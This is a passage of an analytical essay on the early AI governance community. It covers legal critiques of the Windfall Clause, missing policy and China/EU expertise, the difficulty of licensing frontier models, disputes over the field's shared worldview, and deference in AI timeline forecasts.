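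John Bridge, a lawyer, made the most detailed legal criticism. He planned to test the clause in seven common-law jurisdictions but shelved the project in 2023. In *England & Wales & Windfalls*, he agreed that directors could lawfully sign. He was much more worried about what would happen if the company later broke its promise, which he covered in a separate post, *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*. English courts normally award damages for a broken contract, and Bridge thought these were unlikely to compensate the recipient adequately. In many situations, courts also wouldn't order the company to keep its promise.

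The damages for breaking the promise could depend heavily on how a court valued it. If the court used the expected value on the day of signing, the company might pay $649 million and keep the $488 billion due in the first year alone. Courts usually assess damages as of the date of the breach, which would be far better for the recipient, but they would still have to estimate decades of uncertain profits. The low expected cost that protects the directors would be a serious weakness if a court also used it to set damages.

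Bridge also looked at good faith, which O'Keefe and his co-authors had expected to help against evasion. American law implies a duty to perform contracts in good faith, but English courts rarely imply one and tend to read even explicit good-faith clauses narrowly. The rule about sale prices also wouldn't help much if a company sold an early version of its system before anyone realised what it was worth, because the price would be low.

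Bridge's third concern was competition law, which the 2020 report had covered in one sentence. If several AI companies signed the clause and publicly urged others to follow, British regulators might treat this as coordination between competitors. The contracts would then be void, and the companies could face fines of up to 10% of their worldwide turnover. Bridge called this reading a stretch, but still advised signatories to avoid loud publicity. That advice is a problem for the original proposal, which relied on signing to earn companies goodwill and on their example to strengthen a norm.

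Another critic objected on corporate governance grounds. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argued that the clause would mostly benefit the companies' managers, who would have more power than under ordinary corporate governance, and that this could intensify the race to build AI.

The paper covered American corporate law thoroughly, but contract remedies and competition law much more thinly. Two lawyers can't be experts in everything, and they invited criticism, with O'Keefe commenting on Bridge's drafts. The criticism still took time to arrive, and it came from close to their own community, since Bridge was writing chiefly for effective altruists with legal training.

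### Questions that came later

The community seems to have examined five other legal questions in detail only after about 2022. The dates below are for the earliest substantial work I could find, so the true dates may be earlier.

| Question | Earliest detailed work | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust limits on cooperation | Bridge, and a paper he cites by Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield | 2023 or earlier |
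| Liability for harm | Gabriel Weil's proposal to reform tort law | 2024 |
| Definitions and thresholds | LawAI's comments to a Californian working group | 2025 |
| Regulators' authority | LawAI's work on bringing technical experts into government | 2025 |
| Federal pre-emption of state law | LawAI's analysis of a proposed moratorium | 2025 |

Tort law determines who pays after someone has been harmed. It also affects behaviour beforehand, and Weil wanted to use it to deter catastrophes that would leave nobody able to sue. Legal definitions also matter, because companies will look for ways around them. If a law covers any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a developer could avoid the law by training a model in two stages, each below the limit, unless the law specifies how to add them up.

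LawAI asks what regulators can already demand from companies and which new powers they would need. Pre-emption is the question of whether federal law overrides state law. In 2025, Congress considered a moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. LawAI concluded that the moratorium raised significant problems under the Byrd Rule, which keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills, and briefed congressional staff. A philosopher could have argued well about whether states should regulate AI but probably wouldn't have known about the Byrd Rule.

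### Who read whom

Legal scholars had been writing about AI for decades before GovAI existed. In 1992 Lawrence Solum published an article asking whether an AI could serve as a trustee. In 2016 Matthew Scherer dealt with three of the five questions in one article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. He discussed why AI is hard to define, proposed an agency that would certify AI systems as safe, and suggested limiting the liability of companies whose systems the agency had certified. On these subjects, the dates in the table show when the community caught up with work that others had published well before.

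The older scholarship didn't cover everything the community needed. Much of it was about robots, driverless cars and other products that harm a few people at a time, where victims can sue and insurers can estimate the risk. Lawsuits and insurance don't work well for a disaster that could bankrupt the company or kill the claimants. As late as 2024, *Open Questions in Law and AI Safety* (Arbel, Copus and colleagues) was still making the case for AI safety law as a field of scholarship. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) similarly argues that technical work on alignment has generally overlooked law. I'd discount both claims a little, because people who announce a new field have some interest in understating earlier work.

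Having a lawyer on the team helped with research as well as drafting. O'Keefe and his co-authors supported their argument with Delaware cases and took one of their safeguards from a law review article by Geoffrey Manne, who had proposed giving an outside party a contractual right to sue a charity's managers if they misused its money. A team without legal training would have been unlikely to find that article.

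The two groups have since moved closer together. Six of the eight legal scholars who wrote the 2024 article appear in LawAI's report for 2025 as visiting fellows or research affiliates. They kept their university posts, much like the political scientists GovAI had hosted in 2019, so the community could have invited legal scholars in the same way years earlier. A citation study would show how much the early researchers had read of Scherer and others like him, but none seems to exist.

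### Was it too early for lawyers?

The best defence of the early community is that lawyers had little to work on, because the laws they would have interpreted didn't exist yet. The EU's AI Act came into force only in August 2024, and LawAI began publishing its commentary on the parts about general-purpose models in early 2026. The Byrd Rule became relevant only when someone put an AI moratorium into a budget bill. Detailed work on either subject in 2018 would have been guesswork.

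This doesn't excuse the gaps in the Windfall Clause. Damages, good faith and competition law were well established in 2020, and Bridge's objections didn't depend on new AI legislation. Lawyers could also have studied liability, since courts would have had to decide it under existing law if an AI system had caused a disaster in 2019. They could have asked which powers regulators already had, a question LawAI now considers one of the more useful ones because the future of AI is so hard to predict.

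Expertise also takes years to build. When the Senate took up the moratorium in June 2025, LawAI advised on subjects ranging from broadband grants to parliamentary procedure. If the Legal Priorities Project had hired one of those idle graduates in the autumn of 2020, that person would have had nearly five years' experience by then.

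## What did the shortage of policy experience and regional knowledge leave out?

Outside CSET, few people in the early community had gotten a rule through a legislature or found an office to run it. Both steps are necessary even when a lawyer has drafted a rule that a court will uphold. GovAI's political scientists mostly studied relations between states or public opinion, so their research gave them no particular reason to know how an agency gets its budget.

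### What employers were short of

In 2023 a researcher interviewed a few people who were hiring at research institutes, think tanks and AI companies. The interviewees are unnamed, but their employers included GovAI and Rethink Priorities. All of them wanted people who could write concrete proposals about what a government or an AI company should do. Chances to change policy had become more frequent, but few candidates could use them.

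AI governance work requires judging whether a policy would do more good than harm and working out which officials would have to do what to bring it about. These skills don't often go together. If one applicant in ten had each skill and the skills were unrelated, one in a hundred would have both, or two or three of the roughly 250 people who applied for GovAI's first fellowship.

Some employers also said that junior researchers knew too few facts about institutions' powers, how officials actually reach decisions, how the United States came to regulate cybersecurity, and the relevant areas of law. Some juniors had instead concentrated on learning who was working on what in AI governance, which employers valued less because a new recruit can pick it up quickly. The recruitment pipeline taught this well. Someone who had done a reading course, two conferences and a summer fellowship would know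 many of the people in the field but quite possibly no one in a government ministry.

This evidence is anecdotal, and managers in most professions complain that graduates lack practical knowledge. It also describes demand in 2023, when governments wanted far more advice on AI than they did in 2018. Still, these employers recruited largely from people the early community had trained, so their complaints are some evidence about that training.

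In another set of conversations in 2023, AI governance professionals listed more gaps. They said the field had few people who had negotiated agreements among several parties, designed regulations, or explained technical subjects to policymakers. They also wanted engineers to build tests for dangerous models, hardware specialists to help with policy on computing power, and information security experts.

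Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, put the technical shortage first. They compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the available tools, and found that governments were relying on methods that nobody had fully developed. They cite a 2017 figure that fewer than 1% of people finishing AI doctorates in the United States went into government, while over 65% went to companies. They acknowledge that there is little evidence on how well prepared governments are. They were writing for a machine learning conference whose members they hoped to recruit, so they naturally dwelt on what those members could offer.

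A ministry can lack both someone who understands chips and someone who knows how to write a rule about them. The accounts are therefore compatible, but together they weaken the simplest version of the criticism, that a few more former officials would have fixed the field.

### What knowledge of government adds

To estimate the expected value of a policy, a researcher must include the chance that a government adopts it and the chance that it then works. Suppose one proposal would lower some risk by ten points if a government carried it out in full, but there is only a 5% chance of that. Another would lower the risk by two points and has a 50% chance. The expected reduction is half a point for the first and one point for the second. Someone who knows a lot about AI can spend months refining the estimates of how much each proposal would lower the risk, but the ranking depends mainly on how likely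 each is to be carried out.

Political scientists and scholars of public administration study what changes those percentages, including procedure. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and the Council, which represents the member states, gave its final approval in May 2024. The first draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Member states and the European Parliament added them during the negotiations, so anyone who wanted to influence those rules had to know who was working on the text at that stage.

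In the United States most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, which is one reason presidents turn to executive orders. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the federal government. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025 without a vote in Congress. A researcher who compared only the content of a bill and an order might have thought them equally good, overlooking that an order is easier to undo than a law.

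A law also needs an agency that can carry it out. Reuel and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 groundings. The Federal Aviation Administration had long experience and the power to ground aircraft, but its engineers didn't fully understand the flight-control software implicated in the crashes. The software ended up in a low-risk category and escaped closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. Researchers who recommend "an AI regulator" in the abstract tend to assume it will be competent, but the aviation case suggests that much of the difficulty lies in making it so.

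Companies have far more at stake in a technical rule than any member of the public does, so they are the ones who take part in drafting it. The bodies that set technical standards rely mostly on industry experts. This does little harm when a standard helps devices work together. But if a law tells companies to follow the standard, they are helping to write their own obligations, and the rules may end up serving the industry, a problem known as regulatory capture.

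The early community anticipated some of this. Peter Cihon urged more attention to international standards in a 2019 report for GovAI, which Reuel and colleagues cited when they made a similar argument five years later.

### A licence to train a large model

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate hearing that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Scherer had proposed an earlier version of the idea, a certifying agency. A licensing system, in which a company would need permission before it trained or released a very powerful model, is easier to describe than to run.

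The agency would first have to decide which companies must apply. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so the usual substitute is the amount of computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters therefore reaches that threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. The Act counts cumulative computation, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by training in stages.

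The agency would then have to find out who was training such a model. A data centre with 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days if each chip performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. An inspector could see the building and its electricity bill, but the chips might be running an older model for customers. Reuel and colleagues reported in 2024 that no method existed for verifying whether a developer was training a large model. Some researchers had proposed chips that count and report their own computations, but that would mean changing the hardware.

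Even if the company applies honestly, the agency must still decide whether the model is safe enough. In 2024, there were no tests for many of the relevant dangers, and experts were unsure how well the existing tests measured what they were supposed to. The agency could hire outside auditors, but these were also scarce, and the people best able to judge an application often worked for the applicants.

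Licensing might also strengthen the companies it was supposed to restrain. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed registration or pre-market approval could favour large, established companies, presumably because they can most easily afford to comply. OpenAI was one of these companies, and although Altman may have been sincere, a senator's adviser with some experience of lobbying would have asked who else wanted the rule.

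The EU and the United States adopted weaker requirements than licensing. The EU's AI Act requires developers above the threshold to notify the Commission, test their models and report serious incidents, and Biden's order required ongoing reports on training and security. Notification means officials don't have to approve each model in advance, but, like licensing, it depends on unverifiable information about who is training what.

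An experienced civil servant would probably have foreseen the trouble with staffing and lobbying, but verification needed a hardware engineer. Neither could have judged whether a licence was worthwhile without some view of how dangerous the models were likely to become, which the early researchers had thought about more than almost anyone.

An international agency would face all of these problems and would also need states to let inspectors in. The early community was better prepared for the international questions. Cihon, Maas and Kemp had written their paper on past international regimes, and Maas also drew lessons for military AI from the control of nuclear weapons. There was much less equivalent work on domestic agencies, such as studies of what aviation or medicines regulators do day to day.

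### What a China specialist changed

In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan for leading the world in AI by 2030, and many Western commentators concluded that China was well on its way. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018) disputed this conclusion using Chinese texts, some of which Ding had translated himself.

He began by showing that Chinese AI policy predated the plan and that Beijing wasn't directing all of it. Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan came out, and ministries, companies, universities and local governments were all pursuing their own interests. In the race models the early researchers liked, "China" is a single player choosing one level of safety. But in practice, a promise from Beijing might not bind a city government that wants a local champion, and a company might care about safety more than its ministry does.

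To test whether China was winning, Ding built an index of each country's share of the world's AI capability. He chose four things that drive AI development, found one or more measures for each, and averaged the results.

| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor market share, funding for one type of chip maker | 5.8% | 46.2% |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0% | 5.5% |
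| Research | AI experts, papers at a leading conference | 16.8% | 37.3% |
| Commercial sector | Number of companies, investment, start-up funding | 25.9% | 41.1% |
| Index | Average of the four | 17 | 33 |

China came out at about half the American level. A common reply at the time was that data would matter most, and there China was ahead. The table gives a way to check this. China leads by 14.5 points on data and trails by 76.1 points on the other three drivers combined, so data would have to count about 5.2 times as much as each of the others for the two countries to draw level. (Ding put it more loosely, at over four times.)

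The index is crude, as he acknowledged. It measures data by counting phone users, which is a poor proxy, and some of its figures were already two or three years old. In 2017 Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's funding for AI start-ups, and American ones 38%. If that were the only measure of the commercial sector, China would score about 23 and the United States about 32, and the gap would shrink by nearly half. The index is therefore a reasonable answer to the claims made in 2018, but it doesn't show who leads today.

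Ding also started ChinAI, a newsletter in which he translated Chinese writing on AI into English. According to GovAI, it had over 6,000 subscribers by the end of 2019. In *What I learned from a year of translating Chinese articles about AI* (2019), he wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analysed major Western news about AI within a day or two, while English speakers saw little of what Chinese experts wrote for each other.

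One of Ding's examples was an essay on Tencent, the Chinese internet company, by the investor Li Guofei, who had interviewed insiders. Li found that Tencent's customer data was scattered among departments that treated it as their own property, and that very few engineers worked only on improving algorithms. Outsiders had assumed that this huge stock of data gave the company an advantage in AI. An analyst who counted users would have missed what Li found, and Ding's own index would not have shown it either.

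The translations also corrected the belief that nobody in China worried about AI. A 2017 book by Tencent's research institute and a Chinese academy discussed the Asilomar AI Principles, a set of safety guidelines from a conference in California, and called for strong regulation. Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had written at length on long-term safety. Zhi-Hua Zhou, who ran a leading laboratory in Nanjing, argued that researchers should stay away from human-level AI even if it proved possible. Other Chinese experts dismissed calls for regulation. An American official who knew none of this might reasonably have assumed there was nobody in China to negotiate with.

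Ding was not an apologist for the Chinese government. The same article describes how the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii took part in the surveillance of Xinjiang.

There is clearer evidence that people heard Ding than that they changed course. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), he said that misinformation could lead the United States to overreact to China. He and Helen Toner testified to Congress that year, and GovAI reports that they had already written in *Foreign Affairs* with Remco Zwetsloot against treating AI as a contest that only one side can win. *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* shows him still correcting misconceptions years later, as a professor of political science. He also argued more broadly that the countries that gain most from a technology are those that spread it through their economies. Lawfare notes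 his view that China does this much less well than people usually suppose.

The mistakes Ding corrected were mostly made by journalists, investors and officials, so they are poor evidence that AI governance researchers misunderstood China. A better candidate for a mistake by the researchers themselves is a 2019 article on export controls by three of his colleagues, Jade Leung, Allan Dafoe and Sophie-Charlotte Fischer. They argued from history that export controls would be a poor tool for AI unless governments used them carefully, and would have a niche role at best. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, and export controls became a central part of its AI policy.

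Governments adopt bad policies too, so this doesn't prove the article wrong, but the article may still have underestimated how much depended on chips. Ding's report had already noted that Chinese factories met less than 13% of the country's demand for integrated circuits, so GovAI had the relevant fact about China. It may have lacked someone who knew the chip industry, or who knew the officials in Washington who were thinking about it.

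### Who read Chinese, and who knew Brussels?

It is not known how many early researchers could read a Chinese policy document. GovAI counted 23 researchers, affiliates and collaborators in 2019, and at least two of them, Ding and Brian Tse, worked on China. Toner had lived in Beijing as a GovAI affiliate before she joined CSET. This is a respectable number for such a small institute, but with so few people, one resignation could have removed a large part of the field's knowledge of China.

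80,000 Hours' *Improving China-Western coordination on global catastrophic risks*, first written in 2018, acknowledged that few people in the wider effective altruism movement knew much about China and that organisations working on AI risk struggled to find people who did. It suggested that at least ten people should gain a good knowledge of the country within a few years, perhaps four of them for AI. *Working on global priorities and outreach in China* reports that the group later grew and helped with Chinese translations of books including Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

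The movement's own requirements made this shortage worse. Many diplomats, journalists and academics in the West already knew China well. But 80,000 Hours wanted specialists whom effective altruists also trusted, because organisations would otherwise find their assessments difficult to use. It had some reason for this, since foreign policy experts usually think in terms of national interest, while the movement wanted to help everyone equally. Even so, an institute that needs to know how a Chinese ministry works can ask an expert with no ties to effective altruism.

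Training such people from scratch is slow. 80,000 Hours estimated that an English speaker would need 6 to 18 months of full-time study to hold a conversation in Chinese, and several years to use written Chinese professionally. It also warned that living in China, or possibly even visiting, could disqualify a person from some Western government jobs. Someone starting a career who wanted both regional knowledge and policy experience might therefore have found that time spent in China ruled out some of the jobs that would have provided policy experience.

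Small translation mistakes could do damage. One possible Chinese translation of "existential risk" closely resembled the title of a computer game. An early translation of "effective altruism" implied great self-sacrifice and sounded like a political ideology, which is a problem in China, where the government distrusts independent movements.

Some effective altruists later asked 15 China scholars, mostly at European universities, how to do good research on the country. Like Ding, several of the scholars warned against treating China as a single actor. Nearly all thought the language was important, but they disagreed about how well a researcher needed to know it. The interviewers worried that their community might have nobody to catch its errors, because few people in it worked on China and hardly anyone else was asking the same questions.

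The early AI safety community also had few contacts in China. Ding found that only one of the more than 150 people at the 2017 Asilomar conference in California worked for a Chinese institution, and he left that institution soon afterward. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons, three were at Chinese institutions, all at one university in Hong Kong. China had about 13% of the world's AI experts by Ding's figures, so a proportional share of the signatories would have been around 450. Some Chinese researchers may have had good reasons to avoid signing a foreign letter about weapons, but politics doesn't easily explain the low attendance at Asilomar.

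Knowledge of Brussels seems to have been even thinner. In 2018 Dafoe spoke at a hearing of the European Parliament's subcommittee on security and defence, and Miles Brundage wrote a chapter on optimism about AI for the Parliament's foresight unit, but both were guests. GovAI's list of research for 2018 and 2019 includes several pieces on China and several on American public opinion, but none on how the EU makes law. This had begun to change by 2022, when GovAI's Markus Anderljung co-wrote a study of how EU rules on AI might spread to other countries. But in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, Rethink Priorities was hoping to hire for four subjects: computing power, AI companies, China and American regulation.

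The early community made few predictions about the EU AI Act, which may be why it has no well-known wrong ones. If the shortage did any harm, it was probably that the community missed a chance to influence the first draft, which left out general-purpose models, the systems the community worried about most. People with experience of the European Commission would have known whom to approach before 2021, but it is unclear whether officials would have listened to warnings about such models when few voters had heard of them.

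### The specialists at CSET

The strongest evidence against this shortage is the early staff of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* describes seven of the people who joined Jason Matheny when CSET started in January 2019, four of whom had worked in parts of the US government that deal with security. William Hannas had taught Chinese at Georgetown before becoming the main analyst of Chinese science and technology at the CIA's open-source centre. Michael Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on strategic stability between the United States, Russia and China. Jamie Baker had served in the State Department, on the National Security Council, and as chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces. Dewey Murdick had been a senior scientist at the Department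 of Homeland Security.

Georgetown University's *Q&A With Jason Matheny* adds that the first team also included people from public policy and international relations, and one from DeepMind.

Open Philanthropy, the field's main funder, paid for policy experience by funding CSET on a scale that no other institute matched. After the $55 million that launched CSET, it recommended another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August, for a total of about $102 million in under three years. FHI's two large grants, by comparison, came to £14.9 million. The early community therefore put more money into policy experience than into philosophy.

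The critics can fairly answer that this experience was all of one kind. CSET set out to advise American policymakers on security, and the people it started with knew intelligence and defence. None of the seven biographies lists a job at a European institution or at an agency that regulates products. CSET's China analysts could tell Congress what Chinese laboratories were doing, but a country deciding how to inspect AI companies would have needed different advice. Other institutes had a few people with experience elsewhere, such as a CSER researcher who had worked for the Labour Party in the British Parliament for several years before moving to Cambridge.

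Open Philanthropy had partly chosen this emphasis. When it announced the first grant, it worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, might be premature and harmful. It listed the possibility that CSET would attract such government attention as a risk of the grant, and it expected CSET to share its caution. A funder with that view had little reason in 2019 to pay for former regulators who could draft an inspection regime. The caution was defensible when so little was known about advanced AI, but people mostly learn how an agency works by spending years in one, so employers who wanted that knowledge in 2023 couldn't produce it quickly.

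## Did its members share a worldview, and did that narrow their thinking?

Critics say the early community had gaps partly because it lacked expertise, and partly because its members shared an unusual view of what makes the future valuable and took their forecasts about AI from the same few people. If the critics are right, even a staff of lawyers, regulators and China specialists might have asked the same questions and made the same mistakes.

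### The techno-utopian approach

Cremer, then at FHI, and Kemp, then at CSER, made the fullest version of this argument in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which criticised existential risk studies, the research field to which both centres belonged. They argued that a "techno-utopian approach" had dominated the field since Bostrom's early papers, and that it rested on transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists see value in going beyond present human biology, for example through much longer lives or minds that run on computers. Total utilitarians want as much well-being as possible, no matter who has it or when they live. Strong longtermists think that, in at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever has the best expected effect on the far future.

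People who accept all three have reason to put an advanced technological future above almost everything else, because it could contain so many happy lives. Jason Matheny, who later worked in US intelligence and was CSET's first director, put the number of future people at 10¹⁶ or more even if humanity never leaves Earth. Bostrom estimated 10³⁸ people per century for a civilisation that spreads through the surrounding galaxies and simulates people on computers.

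Cremer and Kemp then argue that these values are built into the field's basic definitions. Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that standard, a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major new technology would be an existential catastrophe, as would a nuclear war that kills everyone. Toby Ord later defined existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, leaving open what that potential is. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then settle that question in a "Long Reflection". Cremer and Kemp replied that nobody can tell what threatens our potential without first deciding what it consists of.

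They supported the claim of dominance partly with citation counts. In May 2021, Bostrom's two main papers had 1,046 citations between them, while one of the few papers to propose an alternative had 24. As they acknowledged, the comparison is imperfect. The alternative dated from 2018 and Bostrom's papers from 2002 and 2013, and some of those citing Bostrom presumably disagreed with him. They also described the approach as an "ideal type", which no single author has to match in full. That is a reasonable way to describe a school of thought, but it makes the claim hard to disprove, since a researcher who rejects transhumanism can still count as partly techno-utopian.

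Cremer and Kemp have stronger evidence that the approach is unrepresentative. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism. Only some of those are utilitarians, and fewer still are total utilitarians. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Nobody has asked the general public about all three beliefs, so Cremer and Kemp could only say that the combination is probably rare. It was surely more common among the people the field recruited from. According to *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of how people on LessWrong discuss AI risk, 63.9% of the forum's surveyed users embraced consequentialist ethics. That is far higher than the share among philosophers, though the two surveys may have worded the question differently and few LessWrong users work on governance.

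Cremer and Kemp said it was risky to rely on a single unpopular view when nobody knows which moral theory is right, especially as the researchers were starting to advise governments. They did not infer that the view was false because it was unpopular. They wanted the field to study the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethics of extinction, state its assumptions openly, and borrow methods from disaster research, which studies a society's vulnerability as well as the hazards it faces. They also wanted more varied researchers, and assemblies of ordinary citizens to judge the resulting policies.

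### Two policies that worried them

Ord considered AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, yet he recommended research into safe artificial general intelligence over delaying or halting its development. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience repeated this advice in a report for British policymakers. Cremer and Kemp noticed that the field was often more willing to stop dangerous research in biology than in AI. One possible reason is that a ban on a few kinds of laboratory experiment is easier to enforce, but they had seen no convincing argument for this. They suspected that people in the field wanted advanced AI, which is central to the techno-utopian future, and had no such attachment to experiments on viruses.

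Cremer and Kemp cited a treaty as evidence that governments can stop a technology. The United States used weather modification in the Vietnam War to lengthen the monsoon and disrupt enemy supplies, and a 1976 convention against hostile uses seems to have curtailed further research. The example applies only partly to AI, because no large industry was earning money from weather weapons. Still, finding out whether a halt was feasible would have required studying cases like this one, and Cremer and Kemp thought researchers had mostly assumed the answer in the field's main texts.

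The second policy was surveillance. In a 2019 paper, Bostrom considered a world in which a future invention lets almost anyone cause mass destruction. One remedy he described was for everyone to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, monitored by officials who could send in drones or police. Cremer and Kemp acknowledged that some readers take this as a thought experiment, but pointed out that he published it in a policy journal, with a box of policy implications. Governments have often kept emergency powers after the emergency ended, and researchers who describe a threat to all of humanity give them an unusually good excuse to do so.

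These examples come from existential risk studies in general, and AI governance researchers had less need of the three beliefs. If a policy lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by one in a thousand, it saves eight million of the roughly eight billion people alive today in expectation, not counting future people. Longtermism makes the difference only when the reduction is tiny, since a reduction of one in a billion would save only eight living people in expectation. A researcher could therefore reject all three beliefs and still choose this career because they thought AI was quite likely to cause a disaster, and that forecast was the important assumption they shared with others in the field.

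The choice of subject could still reflect shared values. AlgorithmWatch offers a useful outside view because it works mainly on AI's present effects but also takes long-term risks seriously. Its *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) objects to making artificial general intelligence the sole focus and finds gaps in how longtermists and effective altruists deal with AI's social and political effects.

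### The reaction to the paper

In *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cremer wrote that she and Kemp had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" over the paper. They published version 28, after comments from more than 20 reviewers, about half of whom they had chosen as likely sceptics. Some reviewers told them that the community was already diverse, welcomed criticism and had no dominant techno-utopian approach. According to Cremer, these reviewers then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared offending funders.

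Senior scholars had privately told Cremer and Kemp that criticising central figures could cost them funding from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer said she didn't know whether the fear was justified. She also reported that the best predictor of a hostile review of their paper, "Democratising Risk", was how strongly the reviewer identified with effective altruism. Some people who agreed with the paper, she said, asked her not to name them.

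Several funders replied in the discussion. One grant-maker promised that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any decision he made. A colleague added that whoever had warned them did not speak for Open Philanthropy. William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, said he was sorry about what they had been through and offered to fund more in-depth criticism, as did the head of EA Funds, another grant-maker.

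Both sides may have been right, because researchers who believe that a funder will punish them have a reason to keep quiet even if the funder never would. The denials were easy to make in public, but they gained some support when Open Philanthropy later funded the review of catastrophic risk research that Kemp co-wrote. That is only one case, though, and by then Kemp was a well-known critic whom it would have been embarrassing to drop. It is weak evidence of how the funder would treat criticism from an unknown young researcher applying for a first grant.

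Other readers thought the paper deserved its bad reviews. One called it poorly argued, with too many claims in too little space. This reader said it omitted its opponents' case for "differential" development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, and ignored how hard it is to give future generations a vote. The reader agreed that a field has terrible habits if people lose funding for criticizing its main theory, but thought bad criticism should still lose people funding. The reader also saw a problem with this rule, since the people judging the criticism usually accept the theory. Another participant replied that the rule gave funders the kind of power the paper had warned about.

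### How the ideas spread

Researchers may have agreed because they had all found the same good arguments. Knowing how those arguments reached them helps us judge whether this was the case. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a First Monday article by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, examines how the AI safety community produces and passes on its ideas. They define an epistemic community as a group with clear shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

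They began in 2022, looking first at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker backed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. They then analysed four channels:

1. Web forums and career advice, which bring newcomers in and tell them which problems matter.
2. Forecasting, which turns opinions about when AI will become dangerous into dates and probabilities that other people can repeat.
3. Research papers, many of which researchers post on forums without peer review.
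4. Prize competitions, which reward work on questions that the organisers have chosen.

Each channel can strengthen the next. A student who reads a forecast on a forum may choose a career because of it, write a paper that assumes the forecast date is correct, and enter the paper for a prize judged by people who made similar forecasts. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the Overthink podcast, Ahmed said that members tended to have read the same few books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Ord's *The Precipice*. She also described people building quickly on each other's unreviewed posts because they felt the matter was urgent. Skipping peer review saved them a year or more of waiting, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises the possibility that in avoiding academia's drawbacks they also lost some of its strengths.

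The study is better at explaining how a shared outlook could arise than at measuring how widely it was shared. It started from the grants of a fund committed to effective altruism, so it was bound to find many effective altruists. The people Ahmed described to Overthink came mostly from computing, engineering, mathematics and physics, with some philosophers, so they resemble technical AI safety researchers more than the political scientists at GovAI. She and her colleagues also chose not to examine other communities in depth. Economists also have a canon, prizes and famous working papers, and without a comparison we can't tell whether AI safety was unusually closed.

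### Whose forecasts people adopted

AI governance researchers need a view on when powerful AI will arrive, because a plan that takes 20 years is useless if it is five years away. Most can't work this out alone. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke (2022) suspected that few of the people who quoted a date had formed an independent view, and that everyone's knowledge might go back to "the same (e.g.) ten people". Someone who hears the same forecast from 30 acquaintances may treat it as 30 pieces of evidence when it is only one.

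A reader of Clarke's post had seen this happen in 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI would soon pass a certain threshold and hardly any of them could explain why. They had heard it from smart people they trusted, and when he questioned a couple of them further, the claim turned out to come from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis was proved right about a year later. Deferring to him was sensible, but the agreement of a dozen others added no evidence for his claim.

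Clarke and a colleague asked users of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong whose views on AI timelines they deferred to most, second most and third most. They collected 91 responses in October 2022 and published the results in March 2023. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. Giving more weight to first choices changed the order slightly but not the overall pattern.

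This only partly fits Clarke's suspicion. Many people claimed a view of their own, and the range of other names was wider than the organisers had expected. But people on these forums like to claim independence, and someone who spends half an hour adjusting the numbers in Cotra's model could sincerely describe the result as their own. The respondents were self-selected forum users of all kinds, so the survey can't show how often governance researchers deferred. Still, both the most trusted outside forecaster and Karnofsky worked for the field's main funder. An applicant who adopted their dates would have been relying on respected experts and agreeing with the people who paid for the research, and might not have known which mattered more.

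Members could also be quick to dismiss outsiders. Another reader of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* called this "anti-deference" and named two prominent sceptics, Steven Pinker and Gary Marcus, whose doubts might make the community more confident. The same reader listed subjects that the community had neglected but that might bear on timelines, including the history of technology, national security and corporate intellectual property law.

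### Twenty forecasters who are worth two

Averaging several forecasts usually helps because individual mistakes partly cancel out. They cancel less when people make the same mistakes. Suppose that *n* forecasters are equally accurate and that the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent forecasters:

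*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

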